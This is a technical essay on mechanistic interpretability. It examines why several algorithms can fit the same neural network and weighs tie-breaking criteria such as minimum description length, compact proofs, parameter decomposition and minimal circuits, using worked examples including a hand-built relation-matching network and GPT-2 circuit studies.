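# Criteria for privileging one computational description of a neural network

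## How several algorithms can fit the same network

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units joined by numerical weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network performs some task well. Anyone with access to the network can read every weight, but the weights alone do little to explain how it performs the task. The field of mechanistic interpretability looks for better explanations. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's aim as finding intelligible algorithms that faithfully simplify the network's known but opaque details.

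A *computational description* of a network consists of an algorithm and a statement of which network states correspond to which of the algorithm's variables. If the description is right, the network runs, or *implements*, the algorithm.

Several computational descriptions of the same network often pass researchers' tests for correctness, even though some of them contradict one another. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call this *non-identifiability*, by analogy with statistics, where a model is identifiable when the data determine its parameters uniquely. Choosing a single description then requires a further standard, a *tie-breaking criterion*, such as preferring the shortest description or the one that best fits the history of the network's training. Whether such a preference is justified depends on what exactly the descriptions disagree about.

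### Networks and algorithms as causal models

Each unit in a network takes numbers from earlier units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. A unit's output on a given input is its *activation*. Units come in layers, and the layers between input and output are called hidden layers.

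An algorithm, like a network, has quantities that depend on one another. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) therefore treat both as causal models. A *causal model* is a set of variables, each with a rule that sets its value from the values of others. Running the model means setting the input variables and applying the rules in order. An *intervention* overrides a variable's rule and sets the variable to a chosen value, and everything downstream changes accordingly. Typing a number over a formula in a spreadsheet does the same thing.

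A network's outputs do not determine how it computes them, so researchers also intervene on its internal activations. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, trained to track whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. All 30 reach 100% accuracy, but they differ in the size of the smallest set of hidden units that carries the answer. To test a set, the experimenters replaced its activations with those from a different input. They counted the set as carrying the answer if the output changed to match the answer for that input more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

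### Do two pairs show the same relation?

The following sections use an example that Geiger, Harding and Icard took from psychology. A subject sees two pairs of objects, say two shapes and two faces, and judges whether the relation within one pair is the same as the relation within the other. The answer is yes if both pairs match or both pairs differ, and no if only one pair matches. In the simplest version, each object is a 0 or a 1, so there are sixteen possible inputs.

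The obvious algorithm for this, which Geiger, Harding and Icard call M, compares the two inputs in each pair and then compares the results. It has four input variables, A1 to A4. B1 is 1 if A1 equals A2, and 0 otherwise. B2 is 1 if A3 equals A4, and 0 otherwise. The output C is 1 if B1 equals B2, and 0 otherwise.

They also built a network by hand, N, which has thirteen variables: four inputs X1 to X4, two hidden layers of four units each, and an output Y. The first hidden layer computes

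ReLU(X1 − X2), ReLU(X2 − X1), ReLU(X3 − X4), ReLU(X4 − X3).

If the two shapes match, the first two of these units are both zero. If they differ, one of the two is positive. Write p for the sum of those two units, which is the size of the difference between the shapes, and q for the sum of the other two, which is the size of the difference between the faces. The second hidden layer computes ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q. The output unit weights these four numbers by 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, so that

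Y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q)).

An output of zero means yes, and a positive output means no.

| Shapes | Faces | p | q | Y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| same | different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | no |
| different | same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | no |
| different | different | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |

The last two weights must be negative for M to fit N. With +0.99 in both places, the bottom row would give Y = 1.98, and the network would output no where M outputs yes. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues constructed a larger network for the same task, and it also subtracts the corresponding terms.

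To fit M to N, we match each A with the corresponding X. We match B1 with the first two hidden units and read its value as 1 when those two units are equal. We match B2 with the next two units in the same way. We match C with Y and read C as 1 when Y is zero. The second hidden layer corresponds to nothing in M.

To say that this matching is a good one, Geiger, Harding and Icard use a condition called *exact transformation*. Let L be the low-level model (here N) and H the high-level model (here M). Write Run(L, i) for the values that all of L's variables take after intervention i. Then H is an exact transformation of L if

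τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i)) for every permitted intervention i.

Here τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Intervening on the network and translating the resulting state with τ must give the same result as translating the intervention with ω and carrying it out on the algorithm. When this holds for all matched interventions, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network.

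When all four objects are 0, both pairs match, so N gives Y = 0, which means yes. If we overwrite the first two hidden units with 1 and 0, as though the shapes had differed, then p is 1, q is 0 and Y becomes 0.01, which means no. The translated intervention on M sets B1 to 0 while B2 stays at 1. Because B1 and B2 disagree, C becomes 0, which also means no.

The translation τ is simple in N because the builders gave B1 two units of its own. Training, however, tends to spread one quantity over many units and to use one unit for several quantities. Researchers therefore usually start by applying an *alignment map*, a function that re-expresses the network's activations so that parts of them can be matched to an algorithm's variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that in a network trained on this task, no grouping of the raw units revealed M, but rotating the axes of a hidden layer did. More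 flexible maps than rotation allow more matches, and with no limit on the map, any algorithm can be mapped to any network that meets some weak conditions.

There remains the question of which values to use in an intervention. Arbitrary numbers can push a network into states that it never reaches on its own. An *interchange intervention* avoids this by giving an internal variable the value it would have had on a different input. The experimenter runs the network on a source input, records the activations that correspond to the variable, runs the network again on a base input, and pastes the recorded activations in. *Interchange-intervention accuracy*, or IIA, is the share of these interventions after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts:

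IIA = (base–source pairs on which network and algorithm agree) ÷ (all base–source pairs).

Sixteen inputs give 256 base–source pairs. For B1 in the matching above, N and M agree on all 256, so the IIA is 1. In a large network, researchers can't test every pair, so they test a sample. They also accept scores below 1, so they treat *faithfulness* (how closely a description reproduces what the full network does under a stated test) as a matter of degree.

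### A rival to M

Geiger, Harding and Icard introduce a second algorithm, M*, with the same inputs and output as M. One internal variable, D1, compares the two shapes, as B1 does. The other, D2, takes all four inputs and computes the final answer in one step. The output C copies D2, and nothing uses D1.

M and M* give the same answer on all sixteen inputs. They also carry the same information. Anyone who knows D1 and D2 can recover B2, since B2 is 1 exactly when D1 and D2 are equal. So a one-to-one recoding turns any state of M* into a state of M, and back.

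Still, the two algorithms seem easy to tell apart. Suppose we match D1 with the first two hidden units of N, as before, and paste in activations from other inputs. Under M*, the output should never change, because nothing in M* depends on D1. But N's output flips whenever the source and base inputs differ in whether their shapes match. That happens for half of the pairs, so M* gets an IIA of 0.5 for this variable, while M gets 1.

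Interventions distinguish M from M* only if they are required to be simple. The recoding between M and M* applies to interventions as well as to states. Setting B1 to 1 in M corresponds to fixing D1 at 1 in M* and, at the same time, replacing D2's rule with a comparison of A3 and A4 alone. Setting B1 to 0 corresponds to fixing D1 at 0 and making D2 the opposite of that comparison. These compound operations look contrived, but they are suitably modular (one can change B1 while leaving B2 as it was) and they satisfy the equation. If those are the only requirements, a system with the structure of M* also implements M.

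The same method works in the other direction. To describe N by M*, let "setting D1 to 1" mean making N's first two hidden units equal and, at the same time, resetting the third and fourth so that the final answer doesn't change. The experimenter needs all four inputs to know how to reset those two units. This is a strange intervention, but the equation allows it.

Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept the permissive verdict about implementation. They acknowledge the strong intuition that a system with the structure of M* does not *really* run M, but attribute it to our views about good explanation. Philosophers have long debated this question, and Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that naive accounts make implementation trivial.

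### How many descriptions fit a trained network?

Experiments by Méloux and colleagues suggest that cases like M* can arise without anyone deliberately constructing them. They trained a very small network to compute XOR, the function of two bits that is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, which is small enough for a computer to list all the candidate descriptions and test them.

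Méloux and colleagues searched in two ways, which match the two ways researchers look for explanations in practice. The first starts from a *circuit*, a subset of the network's units and connections said to carry out the task. They deleted everything outside the subset, ran the subset as its own network, and called the circuit perfect if it still computed XOR without error. They then tried to read each remaining unit as a logic gate, checking that its activations could stand for the gate's values. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

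The other way starts from an algorithm and looks for places in the network where it fits. Here they chose two candidate algorithms by hand and searched subsets of units for mappings with an IIA of 1. After they discarded mappings that a more inclusive one already covered, 159 remained, including at least one mapping for each algorithm.

The appendix to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* describes another XOR network of the same size, with 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations, and lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit. Two of the 24 use the same activation threshold between 0 and 1 for every unit, but in one, a unit in the second hidden layer is an OR gate, and in the other it is a copy of its first input. The unit's two inputs are "not both bits are 1" and "neither bit is 1". An OR gate and a copy of the first input give different outputs only when the first of these is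 false and the second is true, which would require both bits to be 1 and both to be 0. Since this never happens, checking activations on real inputs cannot settle which gate the unit is. Some of the large number of interpretations therefore comes from testing only cases where the interpretations agree. An intervention that forced the missing combination could test where they differ.

The count from the algorithm-first search is inflated in a similar way. Of the 56 logical formulas for XOR that the researchers tried on the appendix network, four fit perfectly in at least one place. One of the four computes "at least one" and "not both" and requires both to be true. Another computes "neither" and "both" and requires both to be false. These two formulas occupy the same units, with 0 and 1 swapped, and the remaining two are related to each other in the same way. The four formulas therefore amount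 to two distinct algorithms, each of which fits in several places. More than one algorithm still fits the network, but the raw totals overstate the number of deep disagreements.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. The circuit-first figures are lower bounds because the researchers skipped the densest circuits to keep the search manageable. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up on similarly small networks, also reports that wider layers bring more equivalent circuits. Methods that push a network towards sparse connections correlated only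 weakly with uniqueness.

Méloux and colleagues held the width at three units and trained networks to compute up to six logic gates at once. The number of descriptions fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, then showed no significant change. They had expected a fall because they thought a network computing more gates would have to use its activations more efficiently. Training to a lower error only modestly reduced the number of algorithms that fit. They also found several descriptions each for random, untrained networks that happened to compute a gate, so poor training is not the main reason that several algorithms fit the same network.

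The same team also tried a task larger than XOR. They trained a network, still tiny by current standards, to tell handwritten zeros from ones in images from the standard MNIST collection. They could not enumerate the circuits of the whole network, so they separated its last part, a chain of layers with three, three, three and one units, and found 3,209 valid circuits there. Each of these can continue any valid circuit in the earlier part of the network. The whole network therefore has at least 3,209 valid circuits if the earlier part has any, and none otherwise.

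Nobody can enumerate every possible circuit in a language model, but partial searches also find more than one that fits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuits that differ in structure but perform the same function in Pythia language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) examines the extreme case in which two faithful circuits barely overlap. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in pre-trained models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model's answer was uncertain and less common when it was confident, but confidence did not guarantee a unique circuit.

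### Four kinds of multiplicity

"Several descriptions fit" can mean quite different things, and not all of them call for a tie-breaker.

Sometimes the descriptions differ only in their labels. If we define B1 as 1 when the shapes differ instead of when they match, and adjust the rule for C, we get M in different notation. This kind of difference is harmless. Méloux and colleagues tried to keep such cases out of their interpretation counts by always assigning 1 to the larger activations, but the paired formulas for XOR show that some remained in the lists of algorithms.

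Sometimes the descriptions are compatible but differ in *grain*, or how finely they divide the network's states and parts. The full specification of N, the algorithm M, and a bare rule that takes four objects to an answer all describe the same network. Dropping N's second hidden layer, merging units into pairs and merging ranges of activation into single values gives M. Dropping B1 and B2 as well leaves only the bare rule. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that any matching of groups of low-level variables to high-level ones breaks down into three operations: dropping variables, merging variables and merging values. Which grain to use depends on the purpose, and one may have reasons to prefer a particular grain without thinking that descriptions at other grains are false.

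A third possibility is that the descriptions share an algorithm but place parts of it in different units. In the appendix network, "at least one" fits equally well on either of two units in the first hidden layer, while "not both" stays on the remaining unit. Méloux and colleagues count such descriptions as incompatible because they trace different causal routes from input to output. That seems right for an engineer who needs to know which unit to edit, but the difference seems less pressing for someone who only wants to know which algorithm the network runs. Much also depends on whether the alternatives are real duplicates. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* holds that its circuits do the same job, whereas *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports a direct measurement showing that another set of alternative circuits was not functionally interchangeable, which makes those circuits unlikely to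 be copies of a single mechanism.

Two algorithms can also be true rivals at the same level of detail. M and M* each have seven binary variables and compute the same function, but the comparison of the two shapes makes a difference to the answer in M and not in M*. No change of notation or scale removes that disagreement, and the recoding that connects the two algorithms works only by changing what counts as an intervention on a single variable. A tie-breaking criterion is needed in cases like this, and choosing between M and M* is a fair first test for any proposed criterion.

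### Three questions to put to any criterion

A criterion can rule out some descriptions and still leave many equally good ones, without selecting one. Méloux and colleagues considered preferring simpler or sparser explanations, but found that in their experiments this could not single out one. They also asked why anyone should dismiss an entirely different explanation just because it uses one more node.

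Most criteria depend on a prior choice, such as which language to write descriptions in, which inputs to test on, or which interventions to permit. If one description wins under one choice and another wins under a different choice, and there is no reason to prefer either choice, then the criterion has only replaced the problem of choosing a description with the problem of choosing a convention. Small choices can make a large difference. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* compares two standard ways of disabling a neuron, setting its activation to zero and replacing it with a value from elsewhere in the data, and finds that they give completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

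A criterion for choosing between algorithms should give us a reason to think the network runs the one it picks. The rule "prefer whichever algorithm a person wrote down first" would usually pick one algorithm, and the result would not depend on notation or on the choice of test inputs, but being written down first is no reason to think a network runs an algorithm. Anyone who defends shortness, stability, or another virtue of a description needs to explain why that virtue is connected to how the network works.

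## Choosing the shortest description

One natural way to break a tie between descriptions is to take the shortest. The *description length* of something is the number of bits needed to write it down in a stated language. The minimum description length (MDL) principle is to prefer the description with the smallest total length.

The best argument for MDL is that short descriptions rarely fit by luck. There are only about two million binary strings of 20 bits or fewer, so a language can have at most that many descriptions that short. A hundred yes-or-no facts have 2^100 possible outcomes. If the facts were coin flips, the chance that any of those descriptions matched all hundred would be less than one in 2^79. When a 20-bit description does match, we can be confident that it reflects a real regularity. We can't conclude this from a 100-bit match, because some language has a 100-bit description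 for every possible outcome.

As a second argument, Geiger and colleagues suggest that the principles we use to describe a task succinctly may resemble the ones an effective learner uses to generalise. They cite studies in which people and neural networks generalise in ways consistent with MDL, and suggestive evidence that networks begin to generalise as algorithmic structure in the hidden layers replaces memorised answers. If training favours compressible solutions, a short description is more likely to be the true one.

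Both arguments have a gap. The argument from luck shows that a short description captures something real, but two short descriptions can both do that. The argument from learning applies most directly to the function a network learns, and rivals such as M and M* compute the same function. To choose between them, we'd need separate evidence that training also favours compressible *routes* from input to output.

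### The algorithm, the map and the errors

A fair measure of length has to cover everything the description needs in order to work. The standard device is a *two-part code*: write down a hypothesis, then write down the corrections that someone would need to recover the exact data from it. For a neural network, the hypothesis includes the alignment map as well as the algorithm, so

total length = L(algorithm) + L(alignment map) + L(errors, given both).

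The data should include the results of interventions. If they include only the network's outputs, specifying internal variables uses bits without explaining any more of the data, so a description should include them only when they shorten the rule.

M* illustrates how the terms trade off. With D1 matched to the hand-built network N as before, M* mispredicts half of the 256 base–source pairs. A plain list marking which predictions to correct takes one bit per pair, or 256 bits. We could replace the list with a shorter rule, since the errors occur exactly when the shapes match in one input but not the other, but that rule would in effect restore M's dependence on B1.

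Alternatively, we could keep M* and remove the errors by adopting the contrived interventions from the previous section. Their rule for resetting N's hidden units depends on all four inputs and takes 16 bits to write as a table. M*'s poor fit therefore lengthens the total description whether we encode the errors or build the rule into the map.

If we leave out the map's length, M* can use the second option without increasing its total length. Worse, an unlimited map can make almost any algorithm fit, so we would always choose the shortest algorithm for the task, which we could identify without looking inside the network. Geiger and colleagues note that these all-purpose maps must be quite complex, so counting their length removes most of their appeal.

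Even reasonable maps can take many bits to describe. A full rotation of a layer with 768 units has 294,528 free angles. At eight bits per angle, the rotation takes about 2.4 million bits, while the algorithm takes only a couple of dozen. If a researcher needs only one direction for each of two variables, the map takes about 1,500 numbers, or some 12,000 bits, which is still far more than the algorithm. When a paper reports a simple algorithm found through a learned rotation, the algorithm is therefore only a small part of the full description.

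Interpretability researchers met this problem early, in work on *probes*. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A powerful enough probe can score well even on labels randomly assigned to words, so researchers can learn little about the network from high accuracy. In 2020 Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe and correct its mistakes. Random labels then take far more bits than real ones, even where the accuracies are close. The measure penalizes a complicated map from activations to labels, but showing that the network uses the property requires an intervention.

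### M in bits

Even the algorithm's length depends on how we write it. In the two-pairs task, if each object is 0 or 1, a table of answers takes 16 bits, one for each possible input.

M has three gates: B1, B2 and C. Suppose our language describes a gate by listing its output for each combination of its two inputs. That takes four bits per gate, or 12 bits in all. We also have to specify each gate's inputs. B1 takes two of the four inputs, which allows 6 choices. B2 can also use B1, so it takes two of five variables, which allows 10. C can also use B2, so it takes two of six, which allows 15. That makes 6 × 10 × 15 = 900 possible wirings, and picking one takes log₂ 900, or about 9.8 bits. M therefore takes about 21.8 bits, which is more than the table takes.

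If the language's only gate is "same or different", the description of M doesn't have to specify the gates. It takes only the 9.8 bits of wiring, which makes it shorter than the table. A third language might let us define a gate once and reuse it. M would then need one four-bit table instead of three, and would take about 13.8 bits plus the bits needed to mark the reuse. The algorithm is the same in all three languages.

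The example that makes MDL look bad is very small. With k kinds of object instead of two, the table of answers has k⁴ entries. In the first language, the tables for B1 and B2 have k² entries each, C's table still has four, and the description of the wiring stays the same length.

| Kinds of object | Table of answers | M, gates spelled out | M, "same or different" built in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 21.8 | 9.8 |
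| 3 | 81 | 31.8 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 213.8 | 9.8 |

With three kinds of object, M is already the shortest description in either language, and with ten it is the shortest by a wide margin. The argument from luck now also has some force, because a 214-bit description accounts for 10,000 answers.

In the first language, M has a shorter description than M* at every size. D2 takes all four objects as input, so its table is as long as the whole table of answers, and the description of M* also has to include D1 and the copying step. With two kinds of object, the tables for M* take 22 bits before we add any wiring.

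But a language could have three built-in gates: "same or different", "copy", and a gate that takes two pairs and reports whether they show the same relation. Naming one of three gates takes about 1.6 bits. M uses the first gate three times, and M* uses each gate once. If we count the wiring as before, and include the choice of how to pair up D2's inputs, M takes about 14.6 bits and M* about 13.8. M* is shorter however many kinds of object there are, because neither length depends on k. The third gate is a reasonable one to build in, because when the objects are 0s and 1s, it checks whether the number of 1s is even, which is a standard operation in computing.

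### Does the choice of language wash out?

Defenders of MDL have a well-known theorem to appeal to. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x in a programming language U, written K_U(x), is the length of the shortest program in U that prints x. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently developed the idea in the 1960s. The *invariance theorem* states that for any two universal languages U and V, there is a constant c such that

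|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x.

The proof uses an interpreter for V written in U, which makes it possible to run any V program in U. This adds at most the interpreter's length, which doesn't depend on x. Swapping U and V gives the bound in the other direction.

The theorem explains why the table ends up longer than M. The table's length grows much faster, so any fixed advantage that a language gives it eventually disappears. The theorem doesn't help us choose between M and M* in the three-gate language. Both fit every answer, so more data can't overturn the fixed gap between their lengths, which is less than one bit at every size.

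The constant can also be large. An interpreter for a practical programming language takes many thousands of bits, while the algorithms that researchers want to compare may differ by only a few. Under the theorem, description lengths in different languages differ by at most a constant, but the choice between two short algorithms usually depends on differences smaller than that. And since we may choose U freely, we can always give the algorithm with the longer description the shorter one by building it into U as a single command.

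A sensible reply is that we are describing a particular network, so the description language should consist of that network's own operations. N computes weighted sums and applies ReLU, so on this view we can't add other gates to the language just because they would shorten the description.

This does exclude some arbitrary choices, but it gives an awkward result for N itself. Let s be the number of 1s among the four inputs. A network with a single hidden layer can compute

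ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2) − 2 ReLU(s − 3).

As s goes from 0 to 4, this gives 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, which is always correct if zero means yes. It uses four hidden units and 23 weights and offsets, while N uses eight hidden units and 24 nonzero weights. When both methods are written as networks, counting the 1s is therefore slightly shorter than comparing the pairs. But N does not count the 1s. Its first hidden layer gives all zeros whether a pair is two 0s or two 1s, so later layers cannot recover the count.

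We should penalize the counting algorithm for failing to match N's internal states, but the mismatch then excludes it, and the choice of language contributes little to that result. The network's operations also don't determine which parts to describe. We could list single units, directions across many units, or groups of weights spread over several layers, and each choice gives a different description length.

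### Letting the network supply the parts

*Parameter decomposition* is a family of methods for finding the right parts of a network by minimising description length. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) observe that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network is perfectly accurate but longer than necessary, and that its parts each serve several purposes. They instead treat all the network's weights as one long list of numbers and look for components, each a list of the same length, that add up to it.

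MDL motivates three requirements for these components. They must sum to the network's actual weights, which is stricter than matching its behaviour, since different weights can produce the same behaviour. Reproducing the output on any single input should require as few components as possible. Each component should also be as simple as possible, so Braun and colleagues penalise the *rank* of its weight matrices. A rank-one matrix reads a single direction in its input and writes a single direction in its output, and a higher-rank matrix combines several such operations.

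In training, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output on each input. It keeps only the components with the largest effects, runs the network with those alone, and adjusts them until the output matches the original. Braun and colleagues tried this on three toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One stores more features than it has dimensions, another computes more functions than it has neurons, and the third spreads its functions over several layers. The method recovered the mechanisms in all three, with a small error.

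The first version was hard to use in practice, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a method meant to fix its problems. As *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains, the newer method uses rank-one pieces and learns to predict which ones are necessary for each input, instead of keeping a preset number.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) then scaled the approach up to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 main weight matrices into 38,912 rank-one pieces, of which about 10,000 remained in use after training. On average, the model needed 205 pieces at each position in a text, about 2% of those in use. With every piece switched on, the model's prediction loss was 2.72, against 2.71 for the original. Removing or weakening the unneeded pieces raised the loss to between 2.84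 and 3.02, depending on the method.

The method arguably takes the form of its description from the network itself. Many rival methods train a replacement with a different architecture to imitate parts of the network, and the replacement may have structure that the network lacks. In this method, any combination of parameter components is a set of weights that the original architecture could have had. Bushnaq and colleagues still found that short descriptions can go wrong, and two of their examples show how.

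The first is a cheat that invents, for each training input, a component that produces the right output on that input, and declares that the input uses only that component. Each input then has the shortest possible list of active components, but only because the full dictionary of components is enormous. The dictionary amounts to a lookup table, which someone could construct without examining the network. An unrestricted alignment map can similarly make a bad algorithm appear to fit. Bushnaq and colleagues exclude the cheat by requiring that the supposedly unneeded components can be removed in any combination, fully or partly, without changing the output. Their own decomposition only partly meets this requirement. When they searched briefly for a damaging combination, the output changed moderately, but after a longer search it changed drastically.

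In their second example, a toy network has 64 small circuits, and the weights of eight circuits can add up to a rank-one matrix. A method that counts rank-one pieces treats that matrix as a single piece, so it returns eight parts instead of the 64 smaller circuits. To discourage this, Bushnaq and colleagues added a penalty on pieces that are used on many inputs.

The researchers acknowledge that these penalties are proxies. The list of weights used on an input can be short even when the computation those weights carry out takes a long description. They write that the field lacks a principled, general-purpose measure of how simple a component's computation is. So parameter decomposition takes its operations from the network, but the researchers still choose the measure of simplicity.

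When they compared their method with transcoders (replacement networks that imitate a layer using a few active parts at a time), they had no obvious common unit to count, so they counted in three different ways. Their method gave the better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy on all three. A ranking that holds on several measures is more convincing than one based on a single measure. However, the clear advantage disappeared when they gave the methods the same training objective.

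### What should we count?

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) try to make the choice between explanations more systematic. They were responding to cases such as one in which two teams studied the same algorithmic task and gave apparently valid but inconsistent accounts of the same model. Their framework draws on several traditions in the philosophy of science to collect *explanatory virtues*, properties they regard as reliable signs of truth. These include accuracy, the ability to unify different observations, and success on new data. They consider simplicity one of the three most important virtues for choosing between explanations.

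They distinguish three kinds of simplicity. *Parsimony* counts the entities in an explanation, *conciseness* measures its description length in bits, and *complexity* is the length of the shortest program that generates it. These can disagree. In the running example, the table of answers has no internal variables and M has two, so the table is more parsimonious however many kinds of object there are, but M is more concise when there are three or more kinds. I'd trust conciseness here, because parsimony counts a table with 10,000 entries as a single thing.

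Sparse autoencoders rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few directions from a large dictionary, and researchers usually judge them by how few directions are active. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that judging them by description length reduced the tendency to split one feature into many, gave a principled way to choose the dictionary's size, and produced a unique explanation in terms of features. That uniqueness is valuable, but it holds under one way of measuring bits, and another way might pick out different features.

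Another virtue on their list turns out to be MDL in different words. The physicist David Deutsch holds that good explanations are hard to vary, meaning that we can't easily adjust them to suit new data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation E hard to vary if small edits to it cannot increase

log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E,

where accuracy is the probability that E gives to the observed data. With the logarithm in base 2, the first term is minus the number of bits needed to correct E's errors. Maximising the whole expression therefore means minimising the length of a two-part code. But their definition asks only for a *local* maximum. M and M* differ by more than a small edit, so both could be hard to vary.

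Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate *compact proofs*, which Gross and colleagues introduced in 2024, most highly. A researcher turns an explanation of the model into a formal proof of a lower bound on the model's accuracy. A good proof gives a tight bound and takes little computation to check. Running the model on every input gives a perfect bound but is slow, and a researcher who understands the mechanism can take shortcuts. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations led to tighter bounds and to proofs that took less computation to check.

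Suppose the objects in our task come in ten kinds, numbered 0 to 9, and N still answers correctly. Showing this by brute force takes 10,000 runs. A proof that follows M can check the 100 possible pairs of shapes, then the 100 possible pairs of faces. Each pair yields a difference from 0 to 9, so the rest of the network has only 100 combinations of differences to handle, for a total of 300 checks. A proof that follows M* still has to check all 10,000 combinations, because D2 depends on all four objects together.

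This seems to me the best version of the appeal to shortness. The proof has to start from the network's real weights, so it must account for the map's complexity. This version also favours M over M* because of how N works: N reduces each pair to a difference before combining the differences, and only M uses that fact. The totals still depend on what counts as one step of checking, but only a strange choice would make 10,000 checks count as fewer steps than 300. The main limitation is scale. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds this way for much larger models.

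### Does the smallest circuit win?

Most work on language models uses a simpler measure than any of these. Researchers look for a circuit that performs the task with as few connections, or *edges*, as possible, and some benchmarks reward small circuits. Researchers who do this assume that as circuits shrink, they converge on the one that matters.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* tests this assumption on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The main task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The researchers found circuits with a method that learns which edges to keep. To test a circuit, they set the contribution of every edge outside it to zero and checked whether the model still scored the right name higher than the wrong one. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing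 its edges.

The researchers obtained two circuits from a model with roughly 32,500 edges, one with 1,158 edges and the other with 1,289. Each circuit alone gets every test sentence right. The two share only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appear in either. When the researchers deleted either circuit from the model, accuracy fell to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing. Eight further tests, on grammar and on completing code documentation, also gave pairs of accurate circuits, with overlaps between 5% and 11%.

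The paper describes these overlaps as close to chance. For the main task, two random sets of edges of these sizes would share about 46, so 96 is twice the number expected by chance, though still very few. More importantly, the two circuits share 64% of their components. They differ mainly in how information travels between components, and they may still carry out the same algorithm by different routes.

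Repeating the search reveals only a small common core. Across 20 circuits for the main task, 11 of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit appeared in all of them. Without the penalty on overlap, the figure was 20 of 6,560.

Size alone seems a weak reason to prefer the circuit with 1,158 edges over the larger one. Both perform the task equally well, and the ranking depends on which circuits the search happened to find. The 20 circuits averaged about 930 edges, with 99.6% accuracy, so a circuit with 1,158 edges isn't especially small.

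These circuits are also not short in the sense that the argument from luck requires. A circuit with 1,158 edges contains under 4% of the model's 32,500 edges, but specifying which ones takes about 7,200 bits. Each test sentence supplies at most one bit, which is whether the model prefers the right name. Until a circuit has passed more than 7,200 tests, the argument gives no reason to think that its success reflects anything special about those edges.

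The paper explains the multiplicity with a similar argument. If each edge adds a roughly fixed amount to the output, circuits of a given size can vastly outnumber the distinguishable output patterns on a set of prompts. When they do, some different circuits must produce nearly the same outputs, and they also give the same answers if the model scores the right answer clearly above the alternatives. The proof relies on this additive approximation. It also requires more circuits than patterns, a condition that each added prompt makes harder to meet.

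The researchers also found a circuit that really is short, with only three edges. They started from edges that many circuits shared and searched for the smallest set that could still do the task. One edge runs from the input to the first layer's feed-forward block, the next from there to a single attention head in a late layer, and the last from that head to the output. Alone, these three edges get 86.7% of the sentences right. Specifying them takes only about 42 bits, so a hundred or so test sentences are enough to make luck a very unlikely explanation for this accuracy.

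Even so, accuracy stayed at 99.8% or above when the researchers cut any one of the three edges from the full model. If this chain were the only route to the answer, cutting one edge would do as much damage as cutting all three. Cutting two or more lowered accuracy to about 31%, well below chance, so the model now tended to rank the wrong name above the right one.

When all three edges were forbidden, the search could not find a good circuit for the whole task. But the test sentences come in two patterns, depending on which name is repeated first. When the researchers treated each pattern as a separate task, they found sparse and accurate circuits that used none of the three edges. So whether the three-edge core is essential depends on whether we treat the two patterns as one task or two.

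A two-part code doesn't determine which circuit to prefer either. The three-edge circuit takes over 7,000 fewer bits to describe than the 1,158-edge circuit, but it makes mistakes, and correcting them takes a little over half a bit per sentence. The larger circuit therefore gives the shorter total description after about 12,700 sentences. Since anyone can generate more sentences by changing the names, the preferred circuit depends on how many we decide to include.

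One of the paper's comparisons suggests that a better way to reduce the number of candidates is to require circuits to reproduce more of the model's output. Using a different search method, the researchers first required circuits only to produce the right name, and the least similar pair shared 6% of their edges. When circuits had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next word, the lowest overlap rose to 34%. The researchers suspect that the stricter target simply retains edges unrelated to the task, and the circuits did grow from about 320 edges to about 500. But those edges do affect the model's output, and fewer descriptions will fit when they have to account for more of the network's behaviour.

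## Choosing the description that matches the network's parts under intervention

M and M* give the same answer on every input, so requiring a description to reproduce more of the network's output cannot separate them, though it can rule out other candidates. They differ in whether changing the result of the shape comparison would change the answer, which an experimenter with full access to the network can test by making that change.

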